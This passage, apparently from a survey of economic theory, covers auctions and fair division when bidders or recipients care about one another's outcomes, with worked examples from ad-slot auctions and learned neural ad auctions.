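Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that the core is usually empty, even in its most lenient version, where a group breaks away only if its members gain however the others respond. The core is empty unless some buyer's value is at least twice the total loss it would cause the others, and also high enough that no other group could gain from a different winner. In the example, A would need to value the item at $16 or more, twice B's loss of $8. A would have to pay at least $8, or B would offer the seller more to keep the item. A would also have to be left with at least $8 after paying, or B would offer A more than that not to buy.

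The core can be empty even when the efficient winner harms nobody. A resale example in Jehiel and Moldovanu's survey gives payoffs for four firms that want one patent.

| Winner | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Firm 2 | −1 | 10.1 | −1 | −2 | 6.1 |
| Firm 3 | −2 | 0 | 9 | −1 | 6 |
| Firm 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 7 | 6 |

A stable outcome must give the patent to firm 1, because otherwise everyone together could do better. Firms 2, 3 and 4 together can't be paying anything, because if they left, the seller could sell only to firm 1, which doesn't harm them. None of them can be receiving money either, since the others could stop paying it and still sell to firm 1. So each of the three gets zero, and the seller and firm 1 share 6.5. But if the seller sold to firm 2 instead, the seller, firm 1 and firm 2 would have 10.1 − 1 = 9.1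 to share. That sale would be inefficient because it would leave firms 3 and 4 with a loss of 3, but the seller, firm 1 and firm 2 would have more to share than the 6.5 they started with, so no outcome is stable.

With these numbers, the survey shows that if owners can resell the patent until a deadline and can't commit to future sales, Firm 2 ends up with it no matter who owns it first. If every firm could veto a sale, the efficient firm would get it.

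### If no bidder can refuse to pay

Some outcome must still be chosen, and Jeong (2020), in *On the Core of Auctions with Externalities*, looks for the least objectionable one. Jeong distinguishes leaving an outcome because a group can offer the seller more than the seller now gets from leaving because bidders refuse to pay what the outcome requires. The core is nonempty if bidders can't refuse to pay.

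This is because the revenue-maximising outcome described above gives the item to the efficient winner and charges each buyer until its payoff is the worst that any winner could cause it. If the seller and some of the buyers switched to another winner, total value could not rise and the buyers left out could not do worse than they already do, so the group could not gain. In the four-firm example, firm 1 pays 8.5, firm 3 pays 1 and firm 4 pays 2, so the seller earns 11.5, while firm 2 would offer at most 10.1.

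Less extreme payments can work too. In the example with A and B, the seller keeps the item and B can pay anything from $5 to $8. If B paid only $3, A could complain that it would have paid more, and the seller would agree. Jeong calls such a complaint justified envy. If B pays $6, A may still want the item, but it can't offer the seller enough. The cheaper hotel's envy in the earlier VCG outcome was also unjustified, because the seller would have lost by giving it the slot.

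VCG can leave justified envy. With only A and B, it charges B $5, the amount A loses because of B, even though B wins nothing. With C added, it charges nobody, because either B or C alone would be enough to keep A from winning. The seller then earns nothing, although A would pay $5. To remove the envy, B and C must pay at least $5 between them. *Essays on market design and auction theory* (Jeong, 2015) lists both problems, payments from losers and outcomes outside the core, among the weaknesses of VCG with externalities.

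### Leaving an ad auction

Jeong defends the ban on refusals in high-stakes auctions, where bidders care about their reputation and the law can hold them to their bids. Search ad auctions, by contrast, are each worth little, and an advertiser can lower its bid or pause its campaign without breaking a promise. Advertisers also pay only for clicks on their own ads, so the platform can't charge them for keeping a rival off the page.

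The ban is unnecessary in many ad auctions. If other ads harm an advertiser only when its own ad is on the page, an advertiser that leaves gets zero whatever the seller does next. No group without the seller can then get anything, and the core contains the efficient page with each winner paying its full value, as in an ordinary auction. This applies to the hotels and car rental firm, and to the shoe makers that refuse to appear together.

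The ban matters for searches where an advertiser is harmed even if it doesn't bid, such as those for its brand name. If the brand's owner stops bidding, the auction gives the slot to a competitor, so the platform doesn't have to announce a threat. An owner that expects to lose more from the competitor's ad than the price of the slot will keep paying. The more serious danger to the platform is that two firms agree not to bid on each other's names. Antitrust law may forbid such agreements, but it can't force either firm to bid.

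If several advertisers would be harmed by the same competitor winning, each can rely on the others to pay to outbid it, as B and C do. But an advertiser that can leave the auction at any time can also return at any time, so its rivals can't be sure it will stay out. This makes free riding harder than in an auction with a deadline.

Jeong's assumption fits exclusive display deals better because sellers negotiate them in advance and a signed contract binds the advertiser, although an advertiser can still refuse to sign.

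A platform could instead use an auction that never charges losers. Jeong (2020), in *Multidimensional Second-Price (MSP) and English Auctions*, proposes one that considers how much each bidder would pay to beat each particular rival. The winner could not have won at a lower price by misreporting, and a loser could not gain by misreporting to win. The auction also prevents what Jeong calls group winner regret, in which two bidders compete so hard that both do worse than if they had let a third win, like firms 1 and 2 in the $16 million race. In simulations in Jeong's thesis, it raised more revenue and was more efficient than a second-price auction. For a keyword with many advertisers, though, each would have to work out how much it would pay to beat every other advertiser.

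## Dividing goods among people who care about one another's shares

Researchers in fair division study how to split things such as an inheritance, laboratory equipment or a list of chores, usually with no seller and often with no money. Freedom from envy is still one of their main standards, whereas economists who study sales to rivals mostly do not use it. To allow for externalities, fair division researchers had to state exactly what a person imagines when comparing shares.

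In 1967 Duncan Foley proposed asking each person to imagine changing places with everyone else in turn. Under this test, person i envies person j if i would prefer the allocation in which the two swap everything they hold and everyone else keeps what they have. Later economists shortened the test to asking whether anyone prefers another person's share, which is equivalent if people don't care what others hold. Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, returned to Foley's version, and Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang, in *Externalities in Cake Cutting*, arrived at it independently. Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities*, and Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities*, also use it.

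### A separate set of values for each rival

Let Vᵢ(j, x) be what item x is worth to i when j holds it, and suppose these amounts add up across items. If i and j swap, only their own items change hands. Each item that i receives from j changes i's total by

dᵢⱼ(x) = Vᵢ(i, x) − Vᵢ(j, x)

and each item that i gives up changes it by the same amount with the sign reversed. Call dᵢⱼ(x) the stake that i has in x against j. Person i envies j exactly when i's stakes in j's items add up to more than i's stakes in its own.

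Suppose there are two items, and Ann cares who gets them.

| Item | Worth to Ann if she holds it | If Ben holds it | If Cal holds it | Ann's stake against Ben | Ann's stake against Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If Ann holds b and Ben holds a, she does not envy him, even though she would get 3 from his item and gets only 1 from hers. Her total is 1 + 2 = 3 now and would be 3 + 0 = 3 after a swap, so she has no reason to swap. If Cal holds a instead, Ann's total is 1 and a swap would raise it to 3, so she envies him.

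Ann therefore needs one set of stakes for Ben and another for Cal. Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities*, prove that these sets can be any numbers, so knowing how Ann compares herself with Ben doesn't help predict how she compares herself with Cal. The local envy test for a page of ads fails for the same reason, since it relies on each advertiser having a single value per click.

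One set of stakes is enough when people care whether they miss out on an item but not who gets it instead. Mishra, Padala and Gujar (2021) study this case in *Fair Allocation with Special Externalities*. In their example, one item is worth 6 to a person, who loses 1 by missing out on it, and another is worth 5, with a loss of 100 for missing out. The person's stake in each item is the sum of its worth and the loss from missing out, which is 7 for the first and 105 for the second. A person who compared only what the items are worth would choose the first and end up with 6 − 100 = −94, instead of 5 − 1 = 4 from choosing the second. Mishra and colleagues prove that ordinary fair-division methods work in this setting if they use the stakes as the values.

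Deligkas and colleagues find that teams also cause no difficulty. Suppose an item is worth v to a person who holds it, half of v if a teammate does, and nothing if anyone else does. The person's stake is then v/2 against a teammate and v against anyone else. Halving all of a person's stakes against one rival doesn't change who envies whom, so the ordinary methods apply.

### Wanting two other people to swap

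The swap test covers only exchanges that involve the person who is comparing. Aziz and colleagues give an example with three people and one item. The item is worth 1 to the first person if the second holds it, and is worth nothing to anyone in any other case. Giving it to the third person causes no envy, but the first person would gain 1 if the other two swapped.

Brânzei and colleagues propose a stricter standard, swap stability, under which nobody wants any two people to swap shares. They prove that a swap-stable division of the whole resource gives everyone at least 1/n of the value they would get from the division they like best, where n is the number of people. Swap envy-freeness doesn't guarantee this when there are more than two people.

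When a resource such as land or time can be cut anywhere and values vary continuously along it, a swap-stable division always exists. The proof cuts the resource into n shares, each containing exactly 1/n of the total by every measure Vᵢ(j, ·). Swapping any two shares therefore leaves everyone's value unchanged.

Another option is to guarantee everyone a minimum without comparing people's shares. In *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items With Externalities* (2018), Ghodsi, Saleh and Seddighin define a person's extended maximin share as the most they can secure by dividing the items into one bundle per person, if the others then hand out the bundles in the way that is worst for that person. If all effects are positive and people benefit mainly from what they hold themselves, some division gives everyone at least close to half of this share. With negative effects, it may be impossible to guarantee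 any fixed fraction. Mishra and colleagues prove this even for people who don't care who gets the items they miss.

### When removing an item increases envy

If the items can't be cut, an envy-free division may not exist, as when two people both want a single item. The usual remedy is envy-freeness up to one item, or EF1, which allows Ann to envy Ben if removing one item from his bundle would end her envy. Without externalities, an EF1 division always exists, and people can reach one by taking turns choosing their favourite remaining item. If Ben chooses before Ann, she likes her first choice at least as much as his second, her second at least as much as his third, and so on, so only his first item can make her envy him.

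With externalities, removing an item from the envied bundle can make the envy worse, because the envious person may have been glad that the other held that item. Aziz and colleagues show this with two people and three items. The first person holds a and b, and the second holds c. The table gives the second person's values.

| Item | If the first person holds it | If the second person holds it | Second person's stake |
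|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| c | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The second person gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and would get 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 after a swap, so their envy is 3. Without b, the totals are 3 and 7, so their envy rises to 4.

Aziz and colleagues therefore let the removed item come from either bundle and require only that removing some item ends the envy. Removing item a ends it here, so the division is EF1. More generally, a division is envy-free up to k items if, for each pair of people, removing at most k items is enough to end the envy.

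A stricter standard, envy-freeness up to any item (EFX), originally required that removing any single item from the envied bundle end the envy. Aziz and colleagues apply the requirement only to items whose removal reduces the envy. The division above fails this test because removing c from the second person's own bundle reduces the envy from 3 to 2 but doesn't end it.

### Which divisions exist

With two people, each has one rival and so one set of stakes. Aziz and colleagues prove that an EFX division always exists in this case. One person splits the items into two bundles, placing those with the largest stakes first, so that they would accept either bundle. The other person then chooses.

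It can fail with three people, although it can't without externalities. Aziz and colleagues' counterexample has seven items. Everyone has a stake of 5 against everyone else in each of the first six. In the seventh, person 1's stake is 1, while persons 2 and 3 each have a stake of 8 against person 1 and 24 against each other.

- Suppose person 1 gets the seventh item. If person 1 also gets at most one of the six, somebody else holds at least three, which leaves 10 after one is removed, against person 1's 6 at most. If person 1 gets two or more of the six, persons 2 and 3 share the other four at most. One of them has at most 10, while person 1's bundle is still worth at least 13 to that person after losing one of the six.
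- Suppose person 2 gets the seventh item and at least one of the six. Removing one of the six still leaves a stake of 24 for person 3, who can match it only by holding five. Person 1 then has nothing and envies person 3.
- Suppose person 2 gets only the seventh item, which counts for 8 against person 1. Person 1 can then hold at most two of the six, so person 3 holds at least four and person 1 envies person 3.

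Persons 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so this covers every case. An EF1 division does exist. For example, persons 1, 2 and 3 can get two, one and three of the six items, with the seventh going to person 2. This division is EF1 because removing the seventh item ends person 3's envy.

Deligkas and colleagues prove that deciding whether an EFX division exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method is very unlikely. The problem is NP-complete even with three people, or when there can be any number of people but the values take only six different amounts. It becomes manageable if the numbers of people and different amounts are both small.

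Whether an EF1 division always exists remained open for longer. Aziz and colleagues proved that one does for three people if every value is 0 or 1 and nobody would rather see someone else hold an item than hold it themselves. They reduced the problem to a limited number of cases with at most 12 items and checked those by computer. Deligkas and colleagues conjectured that an EF1 division exists for any number of people with values of 0 or 1.

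In January 2026 Connor and colleagues refuted the conjecture and settled how much envy is unavoidable as the number of people grows.

- Some division is always envy-free up to a number of items that grows no faster than √n, however many items there are, and a fast algorithm finds it.
- In some cases no division does better than this, apart from a constant factor, even if every value is 0 or 1 and nobody would rather see someone else hold an item.
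- The second result also holds if people care about the holdings of only one other person, the same for everyone, although the values are then not all 0 or 1.

The algorithm gives each person a bundle close to 1/n of the total by every measure that involves that person. For Ann, these measures are her own stakes against each other person and each other person's stakes against her, 2(n − 1) in all. Such a division exists by a result from discrepancy theory, the mathematics of splitting a collection evenly by many measures at once. The remaining error is small enough that removing a number of large items proportional to √n makes up for it.

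For the lower bound, Ann values every item at 1 no matter whose bundle she compares with her own. The other people come in pairs, each with its own set S of items. In one such pair, Ben counts only the items in S when he compares his bundle with Ann's, and only the items outside S when he compares it with anyone else's. Cal does the opposite. Suppose Ann holds far fewer than 1/n of the items in S. Somebody else holds at least 1/n of them, so Cal needs about that many to keep his envy low. He also needs about as many items outside S as Ann has, so his bundle is larger than hers and she envies him. If Ann holds far too many items in S, she holds too few outside it, and the same argument works with Ben in Cal's place. Low envy therefore requires Ann's bundle to contain close to 1/n of every pair's set, which is impossible for some collections of sets.

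The proof rules out EF1 only for groups of more than 18,000 people, because its lower bound on the number of items to remove, √((n − 1)/2 − 1) / 96, doesn't exceed 1 for smaller groups. Connor and colleagues leave open how small a counterexample can be.

They also design a lottery in which nobody can raise their expected value by lying. It splits the items into n bundles, balanced on each person's stakes against every other person, and assigns the bundles at random, so everyone gets each item with probability 1/n whatever they report. Balancing all n(n − 1) sets of stakes in every bundle is harder, so the guarantee weakens from order √n items to order n items.

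### Adding money

In Velez's model, n people divide n objects and a sum of money, with each person getting one object and some of the money. The objects could be tasks, with the money as salaries, or rooms in a shared flat, with the money as shares of the rent. Velez calls an allocation noncontestable if nobody would prefer to swap both object and money with somebody else.

Velez assumes that externalities are anonymous, meaning that Ann may care what objects and money the others get, but not who among them gets what. Under this assumption, everyone in a noncontestable allocation has their favourite item on the same menu. Velez shows that the noncontestable allocations are exactly those a market would produce if everyone had the same income and each object had a price.

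Money can prevent envy only if people want it enough and there is enough of it. Velez's compensation assumption requires that a person who gets an object but no money be willing to swap with someone who gets some money, however the others divide it. If at least n − 1 people satisfy this assumption and preferences are continuous, a noncontestable allocation exists.

With three people, the proof represents each way of attaching the money to the three objects as a point in a triangle.

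1. Cut the triangle into many small ones and assign the three corners of each small triangle to three different people.
2. At each corner, ask its person which object they would most like if the money were attached in that way. The compensation assumption lets them always name an object with some money attached. One person's corners all lie inside the large triangle, where every object has money, so that person doesn't need the assumption.
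3. Sperner's lemma, a result in combinatorics, then guarantees that some small triangle has three different answers at its corners. Three people want three different objects at almost the same division of the money.
4. Repeat this with smaller and smaller triangles. In the limit, the three want different objects at exactly the same division.

The question in step 2 has an answer only if it doesn't matter who gets the other objects. Velez shows with an example that the theorem can fail otherwise. Person 3 cares only about money. Person 2 also values one object, γ, at $1. Person 1 cares about money but loses $2 if person 2 has γ.

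Person 3 must get at least as much money as anyone else, or they would want to swap. Person 1 must get as much as person 3, because a swap between them doesn't affect who has γ. Person 2 therefore gets no more than either of them, and must have γ, or they would want to swap with whoever does. Person 2 must also get at most $1 less than each of the others, or they would give up γ for the extra money. But then person 1 would gain by swapping with person 2, giving up at most $1 to avoid a loss of $2. So in every allocation someone wants to swap, however much money there is.

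A noncontestable allocation can also be wasteful. In another of Velez's examples, there is no money to share, but people can pay one another. Two of the three people each gain as much when the other loses a small amount as they would from receiving that amount themselves. In the only noncontestable allocations, nobody pays or receives anything. If those two each gave 50 cents to the third person, they would be no worse off and the third would be $1 better off. Velez rules out such waste when each dollar that somebody else holds is worth a fixed fraction of a dollar to you. If that fraction is always below 1/(n − 1) and the budget is large enough, a noncontestable allocation exists, and no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

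### What carries over to ad slots

Ad slot auctions are closest to Velez's problem, since each advertiser gets at most one slot and pays money for it. The swap definition carries over if being off the page counts as an object. For an advertiser without a slot, swapping with one who has a slot is then the same as the replacement comparison.

Anonymity matters for ad slots too. The standard envy results hold on Ghosh and Sayedi's shared pages, where advertisers don't care who else appears. These results fail for hotel A, which minds one neighbour but not another, as person 1 does in Velez's example with γ.

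Other parts of fair division theory don't apply to GSP auctions. In fair division, whoever divides the goods can attach any amount of money to each object. In a GSP auction, the bids determine the payments, so even if some prices would prevent envy, there may be no bids that produce them. Cavallo and Wilkens found this when each advertiser could submit only one bid.

The effects of ads also don't add up across slots. Hotel A gets $1,000 from the top slot with C below it and $400 with B below it. If C's ad doesn't affect A, B's ad in the second slot costs A $600 when A is on top and nothing when A is off the page. If the effects added up, it would cost A the same on every page. The results of Connor and colleagues require effects to add up, so they don't apply to such a page. Velez's theorem doesn't require this, but it does require A not to care which advertiser is beside it.

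Allowing envy up to one item does not help either, because each advertiser holds only one slot. Removing a rival's slot leaves nothing to envy, so almost every page would meet this standard.

The largest difference is the purpose of the envy test. Someone dividing an inheritance uses envy to judge whether the division is fair, and it doesn't matter that the heirs can't force a swap. Edelman and colleagues used envy to predict where the bids in an auction settle, but an advertiser can change only its own bid, and no bid is sure to bring about the swap it wants. Its envy may therefore never change a bid, and the seller may have no reason to grant the swap, so Jeong counts only justified envy.

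## Platforms that predict clicks for the whole page

The platform, unlike an advertiser, can rearrange the ads on a page. If it can predict the clicks each ad would get on every possible page, it can look for the page with the highest total value, and each advertiser still submits only a single per-click bid. The cascade model works this way, but it covers only an ad's effect on the ads below it. Other models let any two ads on a page affect each other, and the newest ones learn these effects from click records.

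### Every ad takes clicks from all the others

Hummel and McAfee, whose click formula showed earlier how such effects can reorder two ads, start from five axioms.

1. An ad gets no clicks if its own quality or its slot's quality is zero.
2. An ad's clicks rise with its own quality.
3. An ad's clicks rise with its slot's quality.
4. A better ad in one slot never brings more clicks to the ads in other slots.
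5. Improving the ad in a good slot costs the remaining ads at least as many clicks as the same improvement in a worse slot.

The standard model satisfies the first three. The last two describe ads that compete for attention. For most formulas that satisfy all five, finding the best page could mean trying every page. The formula given earlier avoids this. Apart from the constant ν, it divides each ad's standard clicks nᵢqᵢ by 1 + λ(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …), so with ν set to 1 the page's total value S satisfies

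S = n₁q₁(b₁ − λS) + n₂q₂(b₂ − λS) + …

Each ad adds its standard clicks times its bid, less λS per standard click for the value the rest of the page loses. If S is the value of the best page, no other page can make the right side larger than S, because that page would then be worth more than the best one. So the best page gives the best slots to the ads with the highest scores q(b − λS). These scores determine both which ads to show and their order, while the scores in the cascade model determined only the order. An ad with a bid below λS lowers the page's total value even if its slot would otherwise be empty.

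The platform doesn't know S until it has found the best page, so it searches for S by bisection. Suppose λ is 4 and two slots have qualities 1 and 0.5. Advertiser X bids $2 with a quality of 10%, and advertiser Y bids $3 with a quality of 5%. The lower limit for S is what the page earns if the platform ranks the ads in the standard way, and the upper limit is what the same page would earn if ads didn't affect each other.

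| Trial value of S per search | Deduction λS | Score of X | Score of Y | Ad on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 cents (lower limit) | $0.73 | 12.7 | 11.3 | X |
| 27.5 cents (upper limit) | $1.10 | 9.0 | 9.5 | Y |
| 22.9 cents (midpoint) | $0.92 | 10.8 | 10.4 | X |

The two limits give different orders, so the platform tries their midpoint, 22.9 cents. The sum of the scores, weighted by slot quality, is 10.8 + 0.5 × 10.4 = 16.0 cents. At the true S, this sum would equal S. The sum falls as S rises, so a sum below 22.9 means that 22.9 is too high, and it becomes the new upper limit. X is now on top at both limits, so the platform stops. The page is worth 18.3 cents per search with X on top, compared with 17.9 cents with Y on top. Each step halves the gap between the limits, so the platform usually needs only a few steps.

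### When prices rise

Each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its slot. If an ad with quality q is above an ad with quality q′ and bid b′, this price is

b′q′/q + λS(1 − q′/q)

where S is the page's value when the upper advertiser bids exactly this price. The first term is the ordinary GSP price. The second is positive if the upper ad has the higher quality. In the example, X would pay $1.50 per click under ordinary GSP and pays $1.85 here.

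Hummel and McAfee's result on prices, mentioned earlier, holds for any model that satisfies the last two axioms. If the upper of two ads has the higher quality, swapping them would give the other ads more clicks, because a high-quality ad takes fewer clicks from them in a worse slot. The upper advertiser's bid must outweigh that gain too, so its price rises. They expect revenue to rise as well, because better ads usually rank higher.

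That forecast holds the bids fixed. X pays $1.85 a click in the top slot and makes about 1 cent per search. It would make 7.1 cents in the lower slot, which is free because nobody else is bidding, so X would lower its bid. Hummel and McAfee leave equilibrium bidding to future work.

### Nobody wants to swap, but the page is inefficient

The envy test also works less well with this formula than in the cascade model. There, swapping two neighbours didn't affect the ads below them, so the ads were in the efficient order if no two neighbours wanted to swap. With this formula, a swap changes the clicks on every other ad.

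Suppose a third advertiser, Z, bids $10 and has a quality of 5%, three slots have qualities 1, 0.8 and 0.4, and all advertisers bid their true values. The page shows Z, X and Y, in that order, and they pay 8.5 cents, 4.5 cents and nothing per search. No advertiser would gain by swapping with another, even if it correctly predicts its clicks after the swap. But the page is worth 45.0 cents per search and would be worth 46.1 cents with Y above X. Swapping X and Y would cost those two 0.6 cents in total and give Z another 1.6 cents. The page passes the test because neither X nor Y takes Z's gain into account.

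### Which models a platform can solve

Hummel and McAfee's formula treats every pair of ads alike, although BMW's ad may hurt Mercedes more than it hurts Kia. *Externalities among Advertisers in Sponsored Search* (Fotakis, Krysta and Telelis, 2011) models how an ad's click-through rate can rise or fall depending on which other ads appear, their order and their distance from it. Under this model, finding even an approximately optimal page is computationally hard.

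Gatti, Rocco and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Models of Externalities in Sponsored Search Auctions*, look for simpler models that still allow such differences. In their models, ads can only harm the ads below them. The table shows how much of the best page's value a platform can guarantee with a fast method and truthful bidding.

| What determines the harm | Can a picture or empty slot reset the user's attention? | Difficulty of finding the best page | Guarantee with K slots |
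|---|---|---|---|
| The upper ad and its slot, for a fixed number of slots below | Either | Fast exact method | All of it |
| Each pair of neighbouring ads, with effects down the whole page | No | No fast method guarantees a fixed share of the value, unless P = NP | 1/K |
| Each pair of neighbouring ads, with effects down the whole page | Yes | No fast method comes arbitrarily close, unless P = NP | 1/2 |

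The second row is related to the problem of finding the longest path in a network. Suppose all ads are worth the same, and for each pair of ads, users either always or never read on from the first to the second. If we draw an arrow from the first to the second whenever users read on, the best page is the longest path along the arrows, because users don't read past a missing arrow.

Pictures make the problem easier because placing them between ads stops the ads from affecting each other. A platform can sort the ads by value per view and put them in slots 1, 3, 5 and so on, with pictures in the other slots. Each ad then earns at least as much as either of the ads that could have filled its slot and the next one in the standard model, so the page keeps at least half of the possible value.

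Gatti and colleagues note that the problem is hard only if the number of slots can grow. With a fixed number, a fast exact method exists in theory. But an auction with 50 ads and five slots has about 254 million possible pages, and the platform has to choose one in milliseconds.

Aggarwal, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online Advertising with Spatial Interactions*, model the effect of layout by treating slots as points on a page and reducing an ad's value when other filled slots are close. The reduction depends on which slots the platform fills, not on which ads fill them. If only the nearest filled slot matters, a fast truthful auction guarantees at least 1/18 of the best value. If every filled slot matters and the reductions multiply, no fast method can guarantee much more than showing a single ad would, unless P = NP. Once the platform has decided which slots to fill, each advertiser has a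 fixed value for each of those slots, so the envy comparison has a clear answer again.

### Learning the effects from click records

Some platforms have replaced click formulas with neural networks that predict the clicks on each ad from the whole list of ads. In *NMA*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2022) built a three-step auction of this kind for Meituan, a Chinese food delivery platform.

1. The auction generates every possible ordered list of ads. For each list, a network predicts the clicks on each ad, taking into account the other ads and the ordinary results.
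2. A second network gives each ad a weight that doesn't depend on its bid. A list's score is the sum of weight × bid × predicted clicks over its ads, and the list with the highest score wins.
3. Each winner pays the loss that its presence causes to the others' weighted value, divided by its own weight and its clicks.

This is VCG with weights, which can raise revenue. Suppose two ads with equal click-through rates compete for one slot, with bids of $10 and $6. Under VCG, the higher bidder wins and pays $6 a click. If its weight is 0.8 and the other ad's is 1, it still wins, with a score of 8 against 6, but pays 6 / 0.8 = $7.50. Advertisers still do best by bidding their true value, because the weights and the set of candidate lists don't depend on the bids. Liao and colleagues tested bids between 0.1 and 1.9 times the true value and found that no advertiser could gain by bidding something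 else. If there are too many ads to list every order, the platform has to generate a shortlist of orders, and whether truthful bidding is still best depends on how it does so.

On Meituan's past data, GSP earned 11% less revenue per thousand ad displays than the new auction, and ordinary VCG earned 17% less. The new auction kept 96.6% of the highest possible total value, compared with 90.4% for GSP. This comparison depends on the network's click predictions, because the data only include clicks on the pages users saw.

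### When a higher bid brings fewer clicks

With larger sets of ads, it is harder to make truthful bidding an advertiser's best strategy. An auction can do this only if bidding more never gets an advertiser fewer clicks. Auctions usually ensure this by giving higher bidders higher slots, but *Contextual Generative Auction with Permutation-level Externalities for Online Advertising* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that on the shopping site Taobao a higher slot sometimes gets fewer clicks.

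They prove that the condition still holds if the platform always chooses the best page. Suppose an advertiser gets c clicks when it bids b, and c′ clicks when it raises its bid to b′. Let R and R′ be the value of the other ads on the two pages. Each page is the best one at its own bid:

bc + R ≥ bc′ + R′

b′c′ + R′ ≥ b′c + R

Adding the inequalities gives (b′ − b)(c′ − c) ≥ 0, so clicks can't fall when the bid rises. This proof resembles the proof that locally envy-free ads are in efficient order, but it compares two bids by one advertiser instead of two advertisers' slots, so it needs no assumption about how a swap affects the other advertisers.

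Trying all 254 million pages takes too long, so Zhu and colleagues train a network to build the page one ad at a time. This network may miss the best page, so the proof no longer applies. They train a second network to set payments that keep regret low, where regret is the most an advertiser could gain by misreporting its value. The table shows their offline results on Taobao data with simulated bids. Revenue is a percentage of the new auction's.

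| Auction | Revenue | Regret, as a share of the advertiser's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 90% | 14.7% |
| Deep Neural Auction, which scores ads without knowing their final order | 95% | 8.4% |
| VCG over all pages | 86% | 0% |
| Highest-revenue truthful auction over all pages | 104% | 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' auction | 100% | 2.1% |

In *NGA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the network places ordinary results on the page along with the ads, but keeps the ordinary results in their own order. The auction also predicts purchases and counts expected orders as a benefit to the platform when it scores a page. In offline tests, its regret was 2.9%, compared with 3.8% for Zhu and colleagues' auction.

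All three auctions raised revenue in live tests.

| Auction | Compared with | Change in revenue per thousand ad displays | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | GSP | +10.9% | 1%, for a month |
| Zhu and colleagues | Deep Neural Auction | +3.2% | 2%, for a week |
| Zheng and colleagues | A version of Zhu and colleagues' auction | +1.9% | 2% |

In Zhu and colleagues' test, sales rose by 6.4% and advertisers' return on their spending by 3.5%, so the extra revenue didn't come only from higher prices. But because at least 98% of the traffic still went through the old auction, advertisers had little reason to change their bids. The tests therefore provide little evidence about revenue after advertisers adapt.

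*A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to slots that a shop and a brand can share. One network chooses the page and sets each payment as a fraction of the advertiser's reported value, so nobody pays more than they bid. The network was not tested live, but on logs with four slots it earned 35% more than VCG and 3% more than the best rival network, with regret below 0.001 on the paper's scale. Although the title mentions externalities, each slot in the formal model has a fixed click-through rate. Neighbouring items influence which ad the network puts in a slot, but not how many clicks the ad gets there.

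### Choosing the candidate pages before seeing the bids

Fang and colleagues argue that a little regret does no harm because advertisers rarely find the most profitable misreport. In *MIRT*, Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues (2026) are less confident in measured regret. They rebuilt the auctions of Zhu and Zheng and their colleagues for a simulated feed and found that advertisers could gain more than 10% by misreporting. They also note that a test may miss some profitable misreports.

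Their example of the problem is an ad for outdoor equipment that gets many clicks directly below a friend's post about hiking. If the advertiser raises its bid, the platform may move the ad up the feed, away from the hiking post, and it then gets fewer clicks.

They use the same approach as Farina and Gatti did for the cascade model, finding the best page within a set that doesn't depend on the bids. A network generates, say, 32 feeds based on the ads, posts and user, without using the bids. The platform then uses the bids to pick the feed with the highest total value, and charges VCG payments computed over the same 32 feeds. An advertiser's bid can't affect which feeds are in the set, so truthful bidding is exactly optimal.

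It is hard to propose good feeds without knowing the bids. In the main test, a feed contains six of ten ads and all 18 posts, so there are about 10²⁶ possible feeds. The network is trained to maximize the value of the best feed in its set, averaged over random bids, so it learns to propose feeds that suit different bids. With 32 feeds, total value was about 3% higher than in either of the rebuilt auctions, and with 256 it was about 5% higher. With 256 feeds, revenue was higher than in Zhu and colleagues' auction for three of the four distributions of bids and 15% lower for the other. All the data were synthetic, and an ad's clicks depended on the posts around it but not on the other ads.

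### Ads inside generated answers and images

When an AI system generates the content, the ads may not have separate slots. In *DiffAuction* (2026), several advertisers appear in one generated image. The auction chooses among configurations, each of which sets how much of the image each advertiser should get. For each configuration, the platform predicts every advertiser's click intent by averaging over past scenes. It then uses weighted bids to pick one configuration, much as Liao and colleagues choose a list, with an added constant for each configuration. The predictions account for how an advertiser's share can affect everyone else's clicks.

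*LERA* (2026) applies auctions to chatbot answers and calls the effect there a "generative externality". Its payment rule accounts for how likely the ad is to appear in the answer organically.

### Regret is not envy

The five learned auctions for lists and feeds are tested for regret rather than envy. If regret is zero for every set of values, truthful bidding is an equilibrium, and the auction's rules determine where every advertiser would be placed if one changed its bid. The platform can therefore predict the bids without a swap or replacement comparison.

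Zero regret doesn't rule out envy, because under VCG payments an advertiser can still prefer another's slot at that slot's price, as in the cascade example with three ads and two slots. Regret tests also use the same click predictions as the auction, so they can't detect a profitable misreport that arises because the predictions are wrong. Farina and Gatti show that VCG may have no equilibrium when the click model is wrong.

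### Harm after the click

A platform that predicts clicks perfectly can still choose the wrong page, because its predictions leave out value externalities. In the original hotel example, A gets 100 clicks in the top slot whether it is shown with the cheaper hotel B or the car rental firm C, but each click is worth $4 to A when shown with B and $10 when shown with C.

A now has to choose one bid for two different values. If it bids $10, the page with A above B appears to be worth 1,000 + 240 = $1,240, more than the $1,200 for A above C, so the platform shows A above B. That page is worth only $640. Under VCG, A pays $560 for clicks worth $400, because B and C would produce $800 without it and B produces $240 with it. If A bids $4, the platform shows B and C, and A gets nothing. Neither bid produces the efficient page, and better click predictions wouldn't help.

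Predicting purchases would reveal part of the harm, but Zheng and colleagues' auction uses those predictions for the platform's goals, and advertisers still bid per click. *DiffAuction* also acknowledges that predicted click intent may not capture the full commercial value of appearing in an image. If a rival makes an advertiser's clicks less valuable, the advertiser can account for this only by bidding per sale or by reporting a separate value for pages that show the rival.
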